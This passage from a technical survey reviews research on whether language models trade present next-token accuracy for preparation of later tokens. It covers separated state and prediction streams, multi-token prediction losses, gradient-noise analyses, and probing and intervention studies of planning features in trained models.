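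This result also complicates the comparison with Delayed State, which uses the same attention mask as Reverse SPS and also stores its lasting information at predict slots. That placement may account for some of the remaining 0.02 gap. 2x Memory doesn't have this problem, because its input slots are permanent, and it trails SPS by a similar amount at most sizes. The two controls have different weaknesses, so their similar results make it more likely that separation itself helps.

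### Where the training signal goes

Monea and colleagues also measured how strongly later losses train each slot. For a slot $p$ at step $i$, they divided the length of the gradient from the loss $k$ tokens ahead by the length of the gradient from the present loss:

$$r(p,k) = \frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_p}\ell_{i+k}\|}{\|\nabla_{\theta_p}\ell_i\|}$$

A ratio of 0.1 at $k = 100$ means that the signal this slot receives from the loss 100 tokens ahead is one-tenth as large as the signal from the present loss. Compared with the standard model, the ratio was higher at SPS input slots and lower at SPS predict slots at every distance up to 512 tokens. In Delayed State, the ratio stayed low at the predict slots. At the input slots, it fell below the SPS ratio beyond 64 tokens, where later slots can no longer read the input slots directly.

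The measurement confirms that SPS sends the present and future gradients to different places, but much of this follows from the design. The present loss reaches an SPS input slot only through attention, which may make the denominator small and the ratio large. The ratio also compares only the gradients' lengths, and Monea and colleagues did not report cosines, so these data can't show whether the two gradients were opposed in the standard model.

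They also tested whether the trained models use what they store. They removed all lasting keys and values more than 64 tokens old and measured how much the loss rose at each position, averaged over 8,000 documents. The loss rose 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in SPS as in Delayed State, so SPS relies more on distant stored information, as expected if its input slots had become better at storing it.

This comparison did not include the standard model. When Kim ran a similar test, limiting attention to the nearest 64 tokens raised the loss of an ordinary transformer by 0.36. The loss rose by 0.32 to 0.40 in four models with separate sets of layers for the two jobs. In two SPS models it rose by 0.23 and 0.83, so the result varies a lot between training runs. Reliance on distant states may differ more between SPS and Delayed State than between separated and ordinary models.

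### Why the gain is not the size of the sacrifice

Even the part of the gain that comes from separation doesn't measure how much present accuracy an ordinary model gives up, because separation can improve a prediction in two ways. The predict slot no longer has to store anything, and the earlier input slots it reads no longer have to predict anything. Only the first change corrects a sacrifice of present accuracy. The second corrects the opposite problem, in which present prediction made the stored information worse.

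The earlier one-parameter example shows the difference. At its best compromise, the present loss was 0.5625 and the future loss 0.1875. If each job had its own parameter, both losses would fall to zero, reducing the total by 0.75. If we swap the weights, so that the present loss is $3t^2$ and the future loss is $(t-1)^2$, the best compromise moves to $t = 0.25$. Separation again reduces the total by 0.75, but the present loss at the compromise is now 0.1875, a third of what it was.

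Measuring the sacrifice requires holding the stored information fixed, as Wu, Morris and Levine did with their local myopic model. That model lowered the loss by 0.02, similar to the remaining gain of SPS over Delayed State, but the two experiments measure different things on different data. No one appears to have trained a predict slot on the frozen states of an ordinary model while controlling for the extra computation.

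### Separation without extra computation

Kim avoided the extra computation by dividing a model's layers between the two jobs instead of running them twice. In the Two-tower model, six layers build the stored states and six others, with their own weights, make the prediction. Each prediction layer reads the states from the state layer at the same depth. In another model, Sequential, every prediction layer instead reads the output of the last state layer. The table compares models with 92 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary tables.

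| Model | Computation per token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 12 layers | 1.00 | 2.865 |
| SPS | 1.83 | 2.797 |
| Two-tower | 1.00 | 2.838 |
| Sequential | 1.00 | 2.801 |
| Sequential, prediction starts from the last stored state | 1.00 | 2.826 |
| The same, with the gradient through that starting point blocked | 1.00 | 2.846 |

Two-tower improves on the standard model by 0.027 with no additional computation, even though each job gets only half the layers. This gain is better evidence for competition than the full SPS gain, but it is smaller at the other sizes, at 0.005 for the smallest model and 0.014 for the largest. Sequential improves more, but its gain is not due to separation alone, because it also lets early prediction layers read fully processed states, which a standard transformer can't do.

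In the last two rows, one hidden state does both jobs, because the last stored state is also the starting point for the prediction. This raises the loss by 0.025 compared with a fresh start, which again suggests some competition. But when Kim blocked the gradient that trains the stored state as a starting point, the loss rose by another 0.020, so that gradient's benefit to the present prediction outweighed any harm to storage. Both rows come from single runs.

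Kim also used linear readouts to see what the hidden states contain. In the separated models, the state layers retain information about the previous token all the way to the top, while the prediction layers gradually lose it as they predict the next token. A 12-layer standard transformer loses most of this information in its last two layers. Next-token prediction seems to overwrite information kept for later tokens, but this may do little harm so late in the network, since no later position uses the last layer's output.

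### Stricter and looser versions

In *Decode-Branch Transformers*, Liu, Wang and Zhao (2026) added a second path that reads the main path's keys and values but never writes any. Unlike in SPS, the main path still has to predict, because the model's output averages the two paths' probabilities and gives the main path at least half the weight. The two-path model had a lower loss than a standard transformer at every training length from about 2 billion to 40 billion tokens. With roughly equal training computation, it also beat a standard model trained on twice as many tokens.

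Liu and colleagues tried taking the answer from the second path alone, which relieved the main path of prediction. This should have helped if predicting the next token competed strongly with preparing for later ones, but the model did worse. Averaging two predictions often improves accuracy by itself, which may have hidden some harm from competition. Still, the results show that a model can gain from a second path without separating the two jobs.

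Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026) made the separation stricter in *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*. Their predict slots write no keys or values, so each slot affects only its own prediction and receives no gradient from the losses on later tokens. In a model with about 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, this lowered the loss from 2.896 to 2.867. Restoring the 64-token window lowered the loss by only another 0.005, so SPS doesn't depend much on letting later tokens read recent predict slots.

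The gain of 0.028 is less than half the gain Monea and colleagues found at 831 million parameters. The data, optimiser and length of training all differed, so it's unclear which of them made the gain smaller. Training the standard model on 50 per cent more tokens recovered about three-quarters of the gain. At equal training computation, the separated model was worse than the standard one by 0.006.

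The approach did better when Langford and colleagues trained an ordinary model first and added the prediction stream later. Adding it after 42.5 per cent of training kept 94 per cent of the gain, and most of the benefit appeared within about 15 billion tokens. At equal computation, models that added the stream late were ahead by 0.005 to 0.009. Evidently, a separate prediction stream can use an ordinary model's stored states with little further training. But the experiments included no equivalent of Delayed State, so we don't know how much of the gain came from separation.

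Monea, Ramji and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers*, tried this separation in models that run the same layers several times for each token. Normally, every pass stores its own keys and values. In their version, only the first pass stores them lastingly, and the later passes read these while keeping their own for a 64-token window. With the same number of passes and under 1 per cent more computation, this lowered the loss by about 0.03 to 0.10.

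Easier training might explain that improvement, though extra computation can't. Reading the first pass's memory gives gradients from the final loss a short route back to the first pass, where the training signal is otherwise weak. When the researchers blocked gradients along this route, the loss rose at every number of passes they tested, and models with more passes often failed to train.

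## Adding explicit losses for future tokens

In ordinary training, a hidden state is rewarded for helping later predictions only through the later positions that attend to it. Multi-token prediction (MTP) adds losses at each position for predicting several tokens beyond the next one. Researchers can measure how much these losses worsen next-token prediction by training the same network with and without them and comparing the next-token loss.

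### One trunk and several heads

An MTP model has a trunk, which is the stack of layers that all its predictions share, and several heads on top of it. One head predicts the next token, and $K$ further heads predict the $K$ tokens after that. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}^{(k)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{(k)}$ is the loss on the token $k$ places beyond the next one. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the extra predictions count, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. Gradients from every head flow into the trunk. After training, developers can discard the extra heads and keep an ordinary language model.

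If training always found the best possible parameters, the extra losses could never lower the next-token loss, because ordinary training would already have reached the lowest value the network allows. They could raise it only because the network has limited capacity, which also causes the trade-off inside ordinary training. Real training is imperfect, so the extra losses can also lower the next-token loss by leading the network to a solution it would otherwise miss, or raise it by making the gradient noisier.

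MTP trains a model to predict later tokens explicitly, whether or not those predictions are useful at later positions, so the resulting drop in next-token performance doesn't estimate what an ordinary model gives up. Like the myopia gap, the drop is also a net effect, because richer hidden states may help later positions even as the extra objective worsens the prediction at the current one.

There are two common designs. In Meta's, the heads work in parallel and use only the text so far. In DeepSeek's, the heads form a chain, and each also receives the true tokens between that text and the token it predicts. Suppose the model has read "The cat sat" and the text continues "on the mat". Meta's first extra head has to predict "the" without receiving "on", while DeepSeek's receives it. DeepSeek's design is closer to the preparation that ordinary training rewards, because a later position that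 reads the state at "sat" also has access to the words in between.

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues at Meta brought the method to large language models in 2024. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) recount in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* that the method harmed smaller models, even on generative tasks such as coding, and began to help only somewhere between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Predicting four tokens worked better for coding than predicting eight.

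*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the current models that use MTP. One reason to use MTP is that it can speed up generation. In speculative decoding, the extra heads draft several tokens and the next-token head checks them all in a single pass, which made Teoh's largest models generate text about 1.7 times as fast. A drafting model trained after pretraining can also provide this speedup, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaced MTP with one.

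### A planning task that next-token training fails

The other reason to accept this tradeoff is that next-token training can fail on simple planning tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) using star graphs, in which several paths lead out from a central node and one of them ends at the goal. The model receives a list of edges, the start and the goal, and has to write out the path from start to goal. Only the first step is hard, because every later node has just one outgoing edge.

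Teacher forcing gives the model the true path so far, which lets it predict each later node by looking up the edge from the previous one. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* that once the model has learned this shortcut, only the first step still supplies a meaningful gradient. The model never learns to work out which path leads to the goal. When it has to write the path itself, it guesses the first step and then follows whichever path that step begins.

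In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reproduced the failure with two paths of five nodes each. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent however many examples they used. Training the model to predict one additional token raised accuracy to 100 per cent with 500,000 examples.

MTP may help because it makes the shortcut less useful, since a single lookup no longer gives the answer. To test whether this fully explains the benefit, Huang and colleagues used binary trees, where the path branches at every intermediate node and the shortcut doesn't work. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger models, but MTP still did better in most settings, especially when data or capacity was limited.

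They then analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on the smallest star graph. An example is the graph with edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, where the goal is 0 and the start is 3. The prompt lists the edges, then the goal, then the start, and the hard step is to predict 6. The easy way is to work backwards by finding 0 in the list of edges and reading off the node before it.

This takes two layers. In the first, positions attend to the token just before them, so the last position, which holds the start, receives the goal, 0, and the position of 0 in the edge 6→0 receives 6. The second layer finds the position in the edge list whose token matches the goal and retrieves the 6 stored there.

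In the simplified model, the extra head reads the first layer directly. At the last position, it is trained to predict the token two places ahead, which is the goal. The goal also always appears just before the last position, so the extra loss trains the first layer to attend to the previous token. The next-token loss reaches the first layer only through the second, which at the start of training spreads its attention evenly over all positions. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient pushes the first layer away from attending to the previous token.

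The network has enough capacity to represent the backward solution under either objective, so next-token training fails here because it doesn't find that solution. On this task, adding a loss on a later token improves the present prediction. The proof covers a narrow setting in which the first layer is trained and then frozen before the second is trained, but Huang and colleagues found the same attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer on larger graphs.

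The benefit depends on how far ahead the model has to look. Mahajan and colleagues found that MTP failed on star graphs with paths of length six and eight, and that even four extra heads did not solve the longer ones. A single extra head trained to predict which tokens appear in the rest of the path, regardless of order, solved both lengths. Zuhri and colleagues' model with four prediction heads scored only 19.5 per cent on graphs with five paths of length five.

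Results on realistic tasks are mixed too. Huang and colleagues trained models to solve logic puzzles by finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. Predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10 to 87 per cent. Mahajan and colleagues trained general language models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Adding one prediction head raised scores on the programming benchmark HumanEval+ from 47.8 to 54.1 per cent, but lowered them on grade-school mathematics problems from 71.6 to 67.8 per cent.

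### The price per unit of look-ahead

Two MTP methods can harm next-token prediction equally while putting very different amounts of future information into the hidden states. Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, therefore divide the harm by the gain and call the result anticipation cost:

$$\text{anticipation cost} = \frac{\text{increase in next-token loss}}{\text{gain in accuracy on later tokens}}$$

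The changes in loss and in accuracy on later tokens are both relative to an ordinary model. Loss is measured in bits per byte of text so that it doesn't depend on how the text is divided into tokens. To measure accuracy on later tokens, Czinczoll and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted linear readouts that predict those tokens from its last hidden state. If a method raises the loss by 0.02 bits per byte and accuracy by 4 percentage points, the loss rises by 0.005 bits per byte for each point of accuracy gained.

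Their own method, LightMTP, predicts hidden states instead of tokens. A small extra network reads the last hidden state at a position and predicts the states that the same model will compute two-thirds of the way up its layers at later positions. One version predicts the states at all of the next four positions, and the other predicts only the fourth. A stop-gradient on these targets prevents training from making them easier to predict. Each version adds at most 1 per cent to the model's parameters.

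Czinczoll and colleagues trained models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages. They used five random seeds for ordinary training and three for each alternative. They report byte-level perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the bits per byte.

| Training method | Byte-level perplexity | Increase in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 1.683 | – |
| LightMTP, all four states | 1.683 | 0.000 |
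| LightMTP, fourth state only | 1.684 | 0.001 |
| Meta's design, linear heads | 1.698 | 0.013 |
| Meta's design, transformer-layer heads | 1.712 | 0.025 |
| DeepSeek's design | 1.762 | 0.066 |

The next-token path was the same size in all these models, so a smaller network doesn't explain the increases. All three versions predicted the next token worse than the ordinary model, even though the Meta and DeepSeek versions trained on 12 to 21 per cent more text. The DeepSeek result is a poor guide to DeepSeek's own models, though, because Czinczoll and colleagues used three extra heads and a loss weight of 1, whereas DeepSeek-V3 used one extra head and a weight that fell from 0.3 to 0.1. Results for the DeepSeek version also varied a lot between seeds.

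LightMTP reduced present performance the least, but its gain in future accuracy was moderate. Meta's linear heads gave the largest gain for tokens two to five places ahead. For tokens about twelve or more places ahead, however, less information could be read from that model's hidden states than from the ordinary model's, so training on the next few tokens seems to have displaced information about more distant ones.

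Adding a penalty that made hidden states at different positions less alike increased LightMTP's accuracy on future tokens, but raised perplexity to 1.689 or 1.694, depending on the version. Czinczoll and colleagues suggest that either the two objectives compete for the same representation or their gradients interfere, but their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

Anticipation cost has weaknesses as a measure. Because it is a ratio, it can be very high for a method with almost no gain. The future-summary method of Mahajan and colleagues raised perplexity only to 1.685, yet its anticipation cost was about a hundred times that of the best LightMTP version. The readouts also use only the last layer. No later position reads that layer's output, so ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping information about later tokens there, even if its middle layers contain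 plenty. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from MTP moving information to the last layer rather than adding it to the network.

Czinczoll and colleagues also tested planning on Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They used targets that had not appeared in training.

| Training method | Tokens or states ahead | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
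| Next token only | – | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek's design | 4 | 55.4% |
| LightMTP, one state | 8 | 56.7% |
| Meta's design, transformer-layer heads | 8 | 58.1% |
| Meta's design, linear heads | 8 | 58.9% |

Ordinary models more often chose a first equation that made the target unreachable, so the improvement seems to come from better planning and not just better arithmetic. The table and the perplexities don't show a trade-off within a single model, because the models in the Countdown test trained on Countdown problems instead of web text. The head sizes given for that test also match a smaller model, with 12 layers and 286 million parameters.

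### Two parts of the multi-token gradient

Teoh argues that much of the harm comes from noise in the way MTP trains its heads. By the time the model reaches a later position, its next-token head predicts the same token that an extra head tried to predict from further back. Write $p$ for the extra head's probabilities, $q$ for the later next-token probabilities and $x$ for the true token, as a vector with a 1 in its place and zeros elsewhere. All the heads share one output matrix $W$, and the gradient at the extra head's hidden state is

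$$W^\top(p - x) = \underbrace{W^\top(p - q)}_{\text{self-distillation}} + \underbrace{W^\top(q - x)}_{\text{residual}}$$

The self-distillation part pulls the early guess toward the prediction the model makes later, with more context. The residual is the error of that later prediction. If the extra head gives the true token a probability of 0.2 and the later prediction gives it 0.6, the total error on that token is −0.8, and each part contributes −0.4. The split is exact, and the gradient for every parameter in the trunk splits into the same two parts.

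The residual contains little that the head can learn from. Suppose the later prediction is perfectly calibrated and gives the token a 60 per cent probability. The residual is then −0.4 in the 60 per cent of cases where the token appears and +0.6 in the other 40 per cent. This averages to zero, but the residual still changes the parameters on any one text. As models improve, their later predictions come closer to the true probabilities, so the useful part of the residual shrinks while the random part remains.

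To measure this, Teoh trained models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters on about 31.5 billion tokens each. Each model had three extra heads in DeepSeek's design, with a loss weight of 1. The signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient is the squared length of its average over many batches, divided by its variance around that average. In the trunk, the self-distillation part had a ratio 4.1 times that of the residual in the smallest model and 4.6 times in the largest. Yet the residual made up about 80 per cent of the MTP gradient.

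Teoh also moved the trunk's hidden states a step along each part and recomputed the next-token loss. Throughout training and at every model size, the self-distillation part lowered the loss and the residual raised it. Teoh treats this only as a proxy, because training updates parameters rather than hidden states, and the result also depends on the optimiser.

Teoh's remedy, Soft-MTP, removes the residual from the training signal to the trunk and the extra heads. It adds $\mathrm{sg}(h^{(k)}) - h^{(k)}$ to each next-token hidden state $h$, where $h^{(k)}$ is the extra head's state for the same target token and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. This difference is zero, so the predictions don't change. But the next-token loss sends the extra head a gradient equal to minus the residual, which cancels the residual already there. The shared output matrix keeps its usual training signal, and the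 change adds almost no computation.

Part of the harm from standard MTP may come from its effect on that output matrix. Teoh measured the matrix's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions it uses to tell tokens apart. In the largest models, the effective rank was 496 after ordinary training, 131 after standard MTP and 437 after Soft-MTP.

### Limited capacity or a noisy signal

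The two explanations lead to different expectations about scale. If the price reflects limited capacity, it should fall as models grow. If it comes from the residual, noise should account for more of it in larger models, because the useful part of the residual shrinks and the random part does not. Teoh's results allow a comparison. Converting the perplexities on held-out web pages into next-token loss, and subtracting the loss of the ordinary model, gives these prices:

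| Parameters | Price of standard MTP | Price of Soft-MTP | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 0.048 | 0.046 | 4% |
| 332 million | 0.040 | 0.036 | 9% |
| 689 million | 0.034 | 0.024 | 28% |
| 1.2 billion | 0.030 | 0.016 | 47% |

Both expectations hold. MTP does less total harm as models grow, and the part of the harm that remains without the residual falls by about two-thirds. The part that Soft-MTP removes grows from 0.002 to 0.014. The residual explains almost none of the harm in the smallest model, so limited capacity is the most likely cause there. In the largest model, the residual explains nearly half. MTP as a whole therefore harms larger models less, although Teoh is right that the harm from the residual increases with size.

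In models with 689 million parameters or more, Soft-MTP lowered the loss on later tokens as well as on the next token. Capacity freed by learning less about later tokens therefore can't alone explain why these models got better at predicting the next one. In the full training runs, the smaller models improved only on the next token.

Some of the apparent effect of model size may come from how long each model trained relative to its size. All the models trained on the same amount of text, about 190 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 27 for the largest. The small models were therefore closer to the limit of what they could learn, where capacity matters most, while the large ones were still improving quickly, where a cleaner gradient helps most. A shorter experiment supports this explanation. When Teoh trained 332-million-parameter models on only 7.3 billion tokens, Soft-MTP lowered both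 losses even at that size.

Differences between studies also suggest that training details matter a great deal. At about four bytes per token, the DeepSeek design raised the loss by roughly 0.18 per token in Czinczoll and colleagues' experiments. The increase was only 0.03 in Teoh's models, which were similar in size and used the same design, number of extra heads and loss weight. This sixfold difference is hard to attribute to capacity. LightMTP's near-zero increase in loss is less informative here, because its targets have no sampling noise from the vocabulary but also require less information about particular tokens.

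Results from larger models are inconclusive. At 7 billion parameters, Zuhri and colleagues' MTP model did worse than the ordinary model on most standard benchmarks, and its perplexity on the final words of short passages was 8.99, compared with the ordinary model's 7.97. However, they had removed three layers from the trunk to make room for the extra heads, so the harm from predicting more tokens can't be separated from the harm from a shallower network. Their alternative trains the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they will appear. It needs only one extra output layer instead of several transformer layers, and its perplexity of 7.64 was better than the ordinary model's.

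The remaining 0.016 increase in next-token loss in Teoh's largest model may not come from limited capacity either. Training on additional losses can slow progress on the main one, and Teoh reports no repeated runs that would show how much results vary by chance. Switching off the extra losses late in training and continuing on the same text could help identify the cause. If capacity is the limit, next-token loss should recover only as information about later tokens disappears from the hidden states. If the cause was noise or slow learning, the loss should begin to recover while that information is still there.

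## Inspecting a trained model for features and plans that serve later tokens

Altering gradients and adding losses changes how much a model prepares for later tokens, but doesn't show what it prepares. To find out, researchers search a trained model's hidden states for features, which are directions that track some property of the text. They then try to determine whether the model learned a feature because it helps predict the next token or because it helps predict later ones.

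### Tracing a feature back through training

If a model is small enough, researchers can train it twice. Rofin and colleagues first train it in the ordinary way and fit a linear readout that recovers some property from the hidden states, such as whether the current word is a verb. The readout supplies a direction $w$, and the feature's value is the inner product of $w$ with the hidden state $r$. They then repeat the run exactly, with the same random seed and the same data in the same order. At every step of the repeat, they compare the feature's value under the current parameters $\theta$ with its value under the final parameters $\theta^*$:

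$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle w, r_\theta \rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*} \rangle\big)^2$$

Each update changes this mismatch a little. The gradient splits exactly into direct, pre-cached and shared parts, so for small steps the change in the mismatch splits in the same way. A part's influence on the feature is the sum of its contributions over the whole training run. The influence is positive if that part pushed the feature towards its final form overall, and negative if it pushed the feature away from it.

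As a made-up example, suppose the feature's value is now 1 and will be 3 in the finished model, so the mismatch (half the squared difference) is 2. In one update, the direct part raises the value by 0.15, the shared part raises it by 0.05 and the pre-cached part lowers it by 0.10. The mismatch falls by about twice the net change, or 0.20. The direct part contributes 0.30 to that fall, the shared part 0.10 and the pre-cached part −0.20.

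Rofin and colleagues tried the method on two toy tasks. In one, the first half of each text is random and the second half repeats the first half's most frequent token. At positions in the first half, the feature "most frequent token so far" came mainly from the shared gradient. This reversed at the tenth token, where predicting the next token first requires the feature.

In the second task, the later tokens are those that most often followed the token "A" earlier. To solve it, a model needs a feature recording that the preceding token was "A", which doesn't help it predict tokens in the random half. The pre-cached gradient produced this feature when the two halves had separate parameters. When they shared parameters, as in a normal transformer, there was no clear pattern, although the models still solved the task. Rofin and colleagues suspect that these models found a less robust shortcut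 through the shared gradient.

### Board squares and grammar

The board game Othello is a harder test, because a model that predicts legal moves has to keep track of the board. Rofin and colleagues call a square useful if flipping its piece would change the set of legal moves, which is true of only some squares at any turn. They trained a six-layer transformer on about five million random games and traced the features for the 16 central squares at every fourth turn. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for each part's influence.

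| Part of the gradient | Squares useful for the next move | Squares useless for the next move |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct gradient trained the model to represent useful squares, and the pre-cached gradient trained it to represent useless ones. Neither had a clear effect on the other kind of square. This is good evidence that the model tracks some squares partly because doing so helps with later moves. But for useless squares, the midpoint of the shared gradient's interval is more than three times that of the pre-cached gradient's, so the model probably tracks these squares mostly because the same circuit is useful at other turns.

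The intervals come from a single trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs. They also don't show whether tracking useless squares makes the next move harder to predict. The board has 64 squares and each hidden state has 256 numbers, so the model may have had room to track every square.

For language, Rofin and colleagues traced twenty grammatical features, such as parts of speech, in their small models of children's stories. They also traced a feature that records how far into the original story a token lies. The direct gradient had much more influence than the pre-cached one on the grammatical features, which could be read out about equally well from myopic and ordinary models. The pre-cached gradient had more influence only on the position feature, and only in the two middle layers. Simple grammar therefore seems to need no preparation, even though the myopic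 models had a much higher loss overall.

### Removing a feature from a finished model

Retraining a large language model to trace its features would cost far too much. For these models, Rofin and colleagues instead remove a feature at one position and observe which predictions change. Let $d_j$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for token $j$ with and without the feature, a measure that is zero when the probabilities are identical. If they remove the feature at position $i$, the ratio is

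$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

$Q$ is the total change in the predictions after the next token, divided by the change in the next-token prediction. A high $Q$ suggests that a feature mainly serves later tokens. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Feature | Change in next prediction | Total change in later predictions | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
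| C | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 1,000 |

Feature A mainly affects later tokens, while feature B mainly affects the next one. Feature C has by far the highest ratio because its effect on the next token is almost zero. It affects later predictions only half as much as A does.

Rofin and colleagues connect $Q$ to training with an approximate proof. If the feature were missing and training continued, gradients from the present and later losses would push the model to restore it. $Q$ estimates the ratio of the later losses' push to the present loss's. The direct and pre-cached gradients both pass through the same hidden state, so each push depends on how much the missing feature raises the corresponding loss. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, the expected rise in loss equals the divergence $d_j$.

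The proof assumes that the effect of the missing feature is roughly linear. It also assumes that the parameters can move the hidden state equally well in every direction, which may not hold in real networks. And it describes only the neighbourhood of the finished model, so a feature that first arose to predict the next token could later acquire a high $Q$ because other circuits began to use it.

The assumption that the probabilities are exactly right matters most for the question of sacrifice, because a model that gives up present accuracy has, by definition, imperfect present predictions. Removing a preparatory feature might improve those predictions, but the divergence wouldn't show this, since it is positive whenever the probabilities change, for better or worse. A feature that helps the next prediction can therefore have the same $Q$ as one that harms it.

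### Code features in Gemma 2

Rofin and colleagues measured $Q$ in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They took their features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise. Of the autoencoder's 16,384 features for layer 15, 14,565 affected the model's predictions enough to analyse. For each of these features, the researchers chose varied texts in which it was strongly active, removed it where it was most active, and followed the predictions over ten more tokens.

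The ratios ranged from 0.002 to about 13,700. The highest belonged to a feature for programming terms, particularly those in class and method definitions. Features for control-flow statements, software licences and colons also had some of the highest ratios. But many of the features with the lowest ratios were for code too, including one for web-page code that refers to scripts and stylesheets. Other features with low ratios responded to French pronouns or to the article "An", which strongly affect the next word.

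Features related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure were more likely than others to have a very high or very low $Q$. The standard deviation of $\ln Q$ was 1.63 for these features and 1.23 for the rest, so one standard deviation multiplies or divides $Q$ by about 5.1 and 3.4, respectively. Rofin and colleagues also amplified individual features while the model wrote freely. Amplifying features with a high $Q$ produced more code and punctuation than average, but amplifying those with a low $Q$ had no similar effect.

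Preparation is plausibly useful in code because once a class definition opens, its structure constrains many later lines, often without affecting the next token. But these features are weak evidence of a sacrifice, because they have so little effect on the next prediction. The top-ranked feature's ratio of 13,700 means that removing it changed later predictions, in total, 13,700 times as much as the next one, so the feature neither noticeably helped nor hurt the next prediction. It may still have used capacity that could have improved that prediction, but removing the feature can't show this.

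### Preparation and look-ahead come apart

Rofin and colleagues found that features with high $Q$, which mainly affect later predictions, tended to contribute less to look-ahead in Gemma 2. They trained linear maps to predict a later token, up to five places ahead, from the model's hidden state, then measured how closely each feature's direction lay to the directions these maps used most. This closeness correlated negatively with $Q$ for every map.

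Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs, features that the model computed for its present prediction. The result counts against treating look-ahead as a sign of preparation, but it doesn't show that models prepare little. A linear map can find only information that points to a particular token by itself. The feature for an open class definition may be essential to later positions, which combine it with the words in between, yet carry almost no information about which token comes five places ahead. Such preparation would have a high $Q$ and contribute little to look-ahead, the pattern Rofin and colleagues found. The test also covers just one layer of one fairly small model, and the angle between two directions is an indirect measure of how much a feature contributes.

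### Reading later tokens from a hidden state

The readouts in this work build on an earlier experiment by Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023). In *Future Lens*, they tested how much a single hidden state of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reveals about the tokens after the next one. In their most successful method, they trained a prompt to bring out as much of this information as possible, copied a hidden state from an unrelated text into it, and let the model continue. For example, a state from the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" should make the model continue the prompt with "New York City".

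The method recovered the model's later predictions with more than 48 per cent accuracy at some layers, compared with 20.1 per cent for a bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it. But Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the later tokens easier to predict too. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in its next-token prediction, from 26 per cent in the least confident group to 95 per cent in the most confident. So the evidence of look-ahead was strongest where the model was nearly certain of the next token, and at those positions it had little accuracy on that token to lose.

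Later work suggests that the information usually reaches only a short distance ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear readouts on three large open models processing ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead, the readouts did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. *ParaScopes* (2025) examined paragraph breaks in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and found information comparable to looking five to ten tokens ahead, with only weak signs of longer plans.

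A model's hidden states seem to predict broad developments in a text further ahead than they predict exact words. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. They marked the main events and classified each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Linear readouts of the hidden state at the end of one event predicted the types of at least the next four events better than chance.

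However, a reader of the same text might also predict these events. If two friends have just quarrelled, a change in their relationship is likely, whether or not the model has prepared one. Jung and colleagues therefore trained similar readouts on a separate embedding model's summaries of the text so far. The hidden states predicted events significantly better than both kinds of text summary only for the next event. They accept that the model's ability to predict events further ahead need not reflect any dedicated planning.

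### When a plan causes what follows

A readout can also find information that the model never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its future tokens are easy to predict from its hidden states, but it isn't planning. Several groups therefore intervene on hidden states and count information there as a plan only if it affects what the model writes.

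Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this idea into a definition with two conditions. The first, future-token encoding, requires the model to have an active feature that promotes some later token when translated directly into vocabulary scores. The second, precursor influence, requires that suppressing the feature at an early position changes the next token, changes at least one of the tokens in between, and removes the later token from the output. If the feature matters only just before the later token appears, they call this improvisation.

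Testing every feature at every position would take millions of interventions per prompt, so Nainani and colleagues first find the set of features that explains most of the next-token prediction, usually 20,000 to 30,000 features. They keep those that promote a token appearing later in the answer, group them by that token and suppress each group together. If suppression satisfies the second part of the definition, they search backwards for the earliest position where the plan matters.

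Nainani and colleagues applied the procedure to Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, using 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. After writing the name of the list, the model wrote a comma because it was going to add a sorting rule that refers to index 1. When they suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, never wrote the rule and failed the test.

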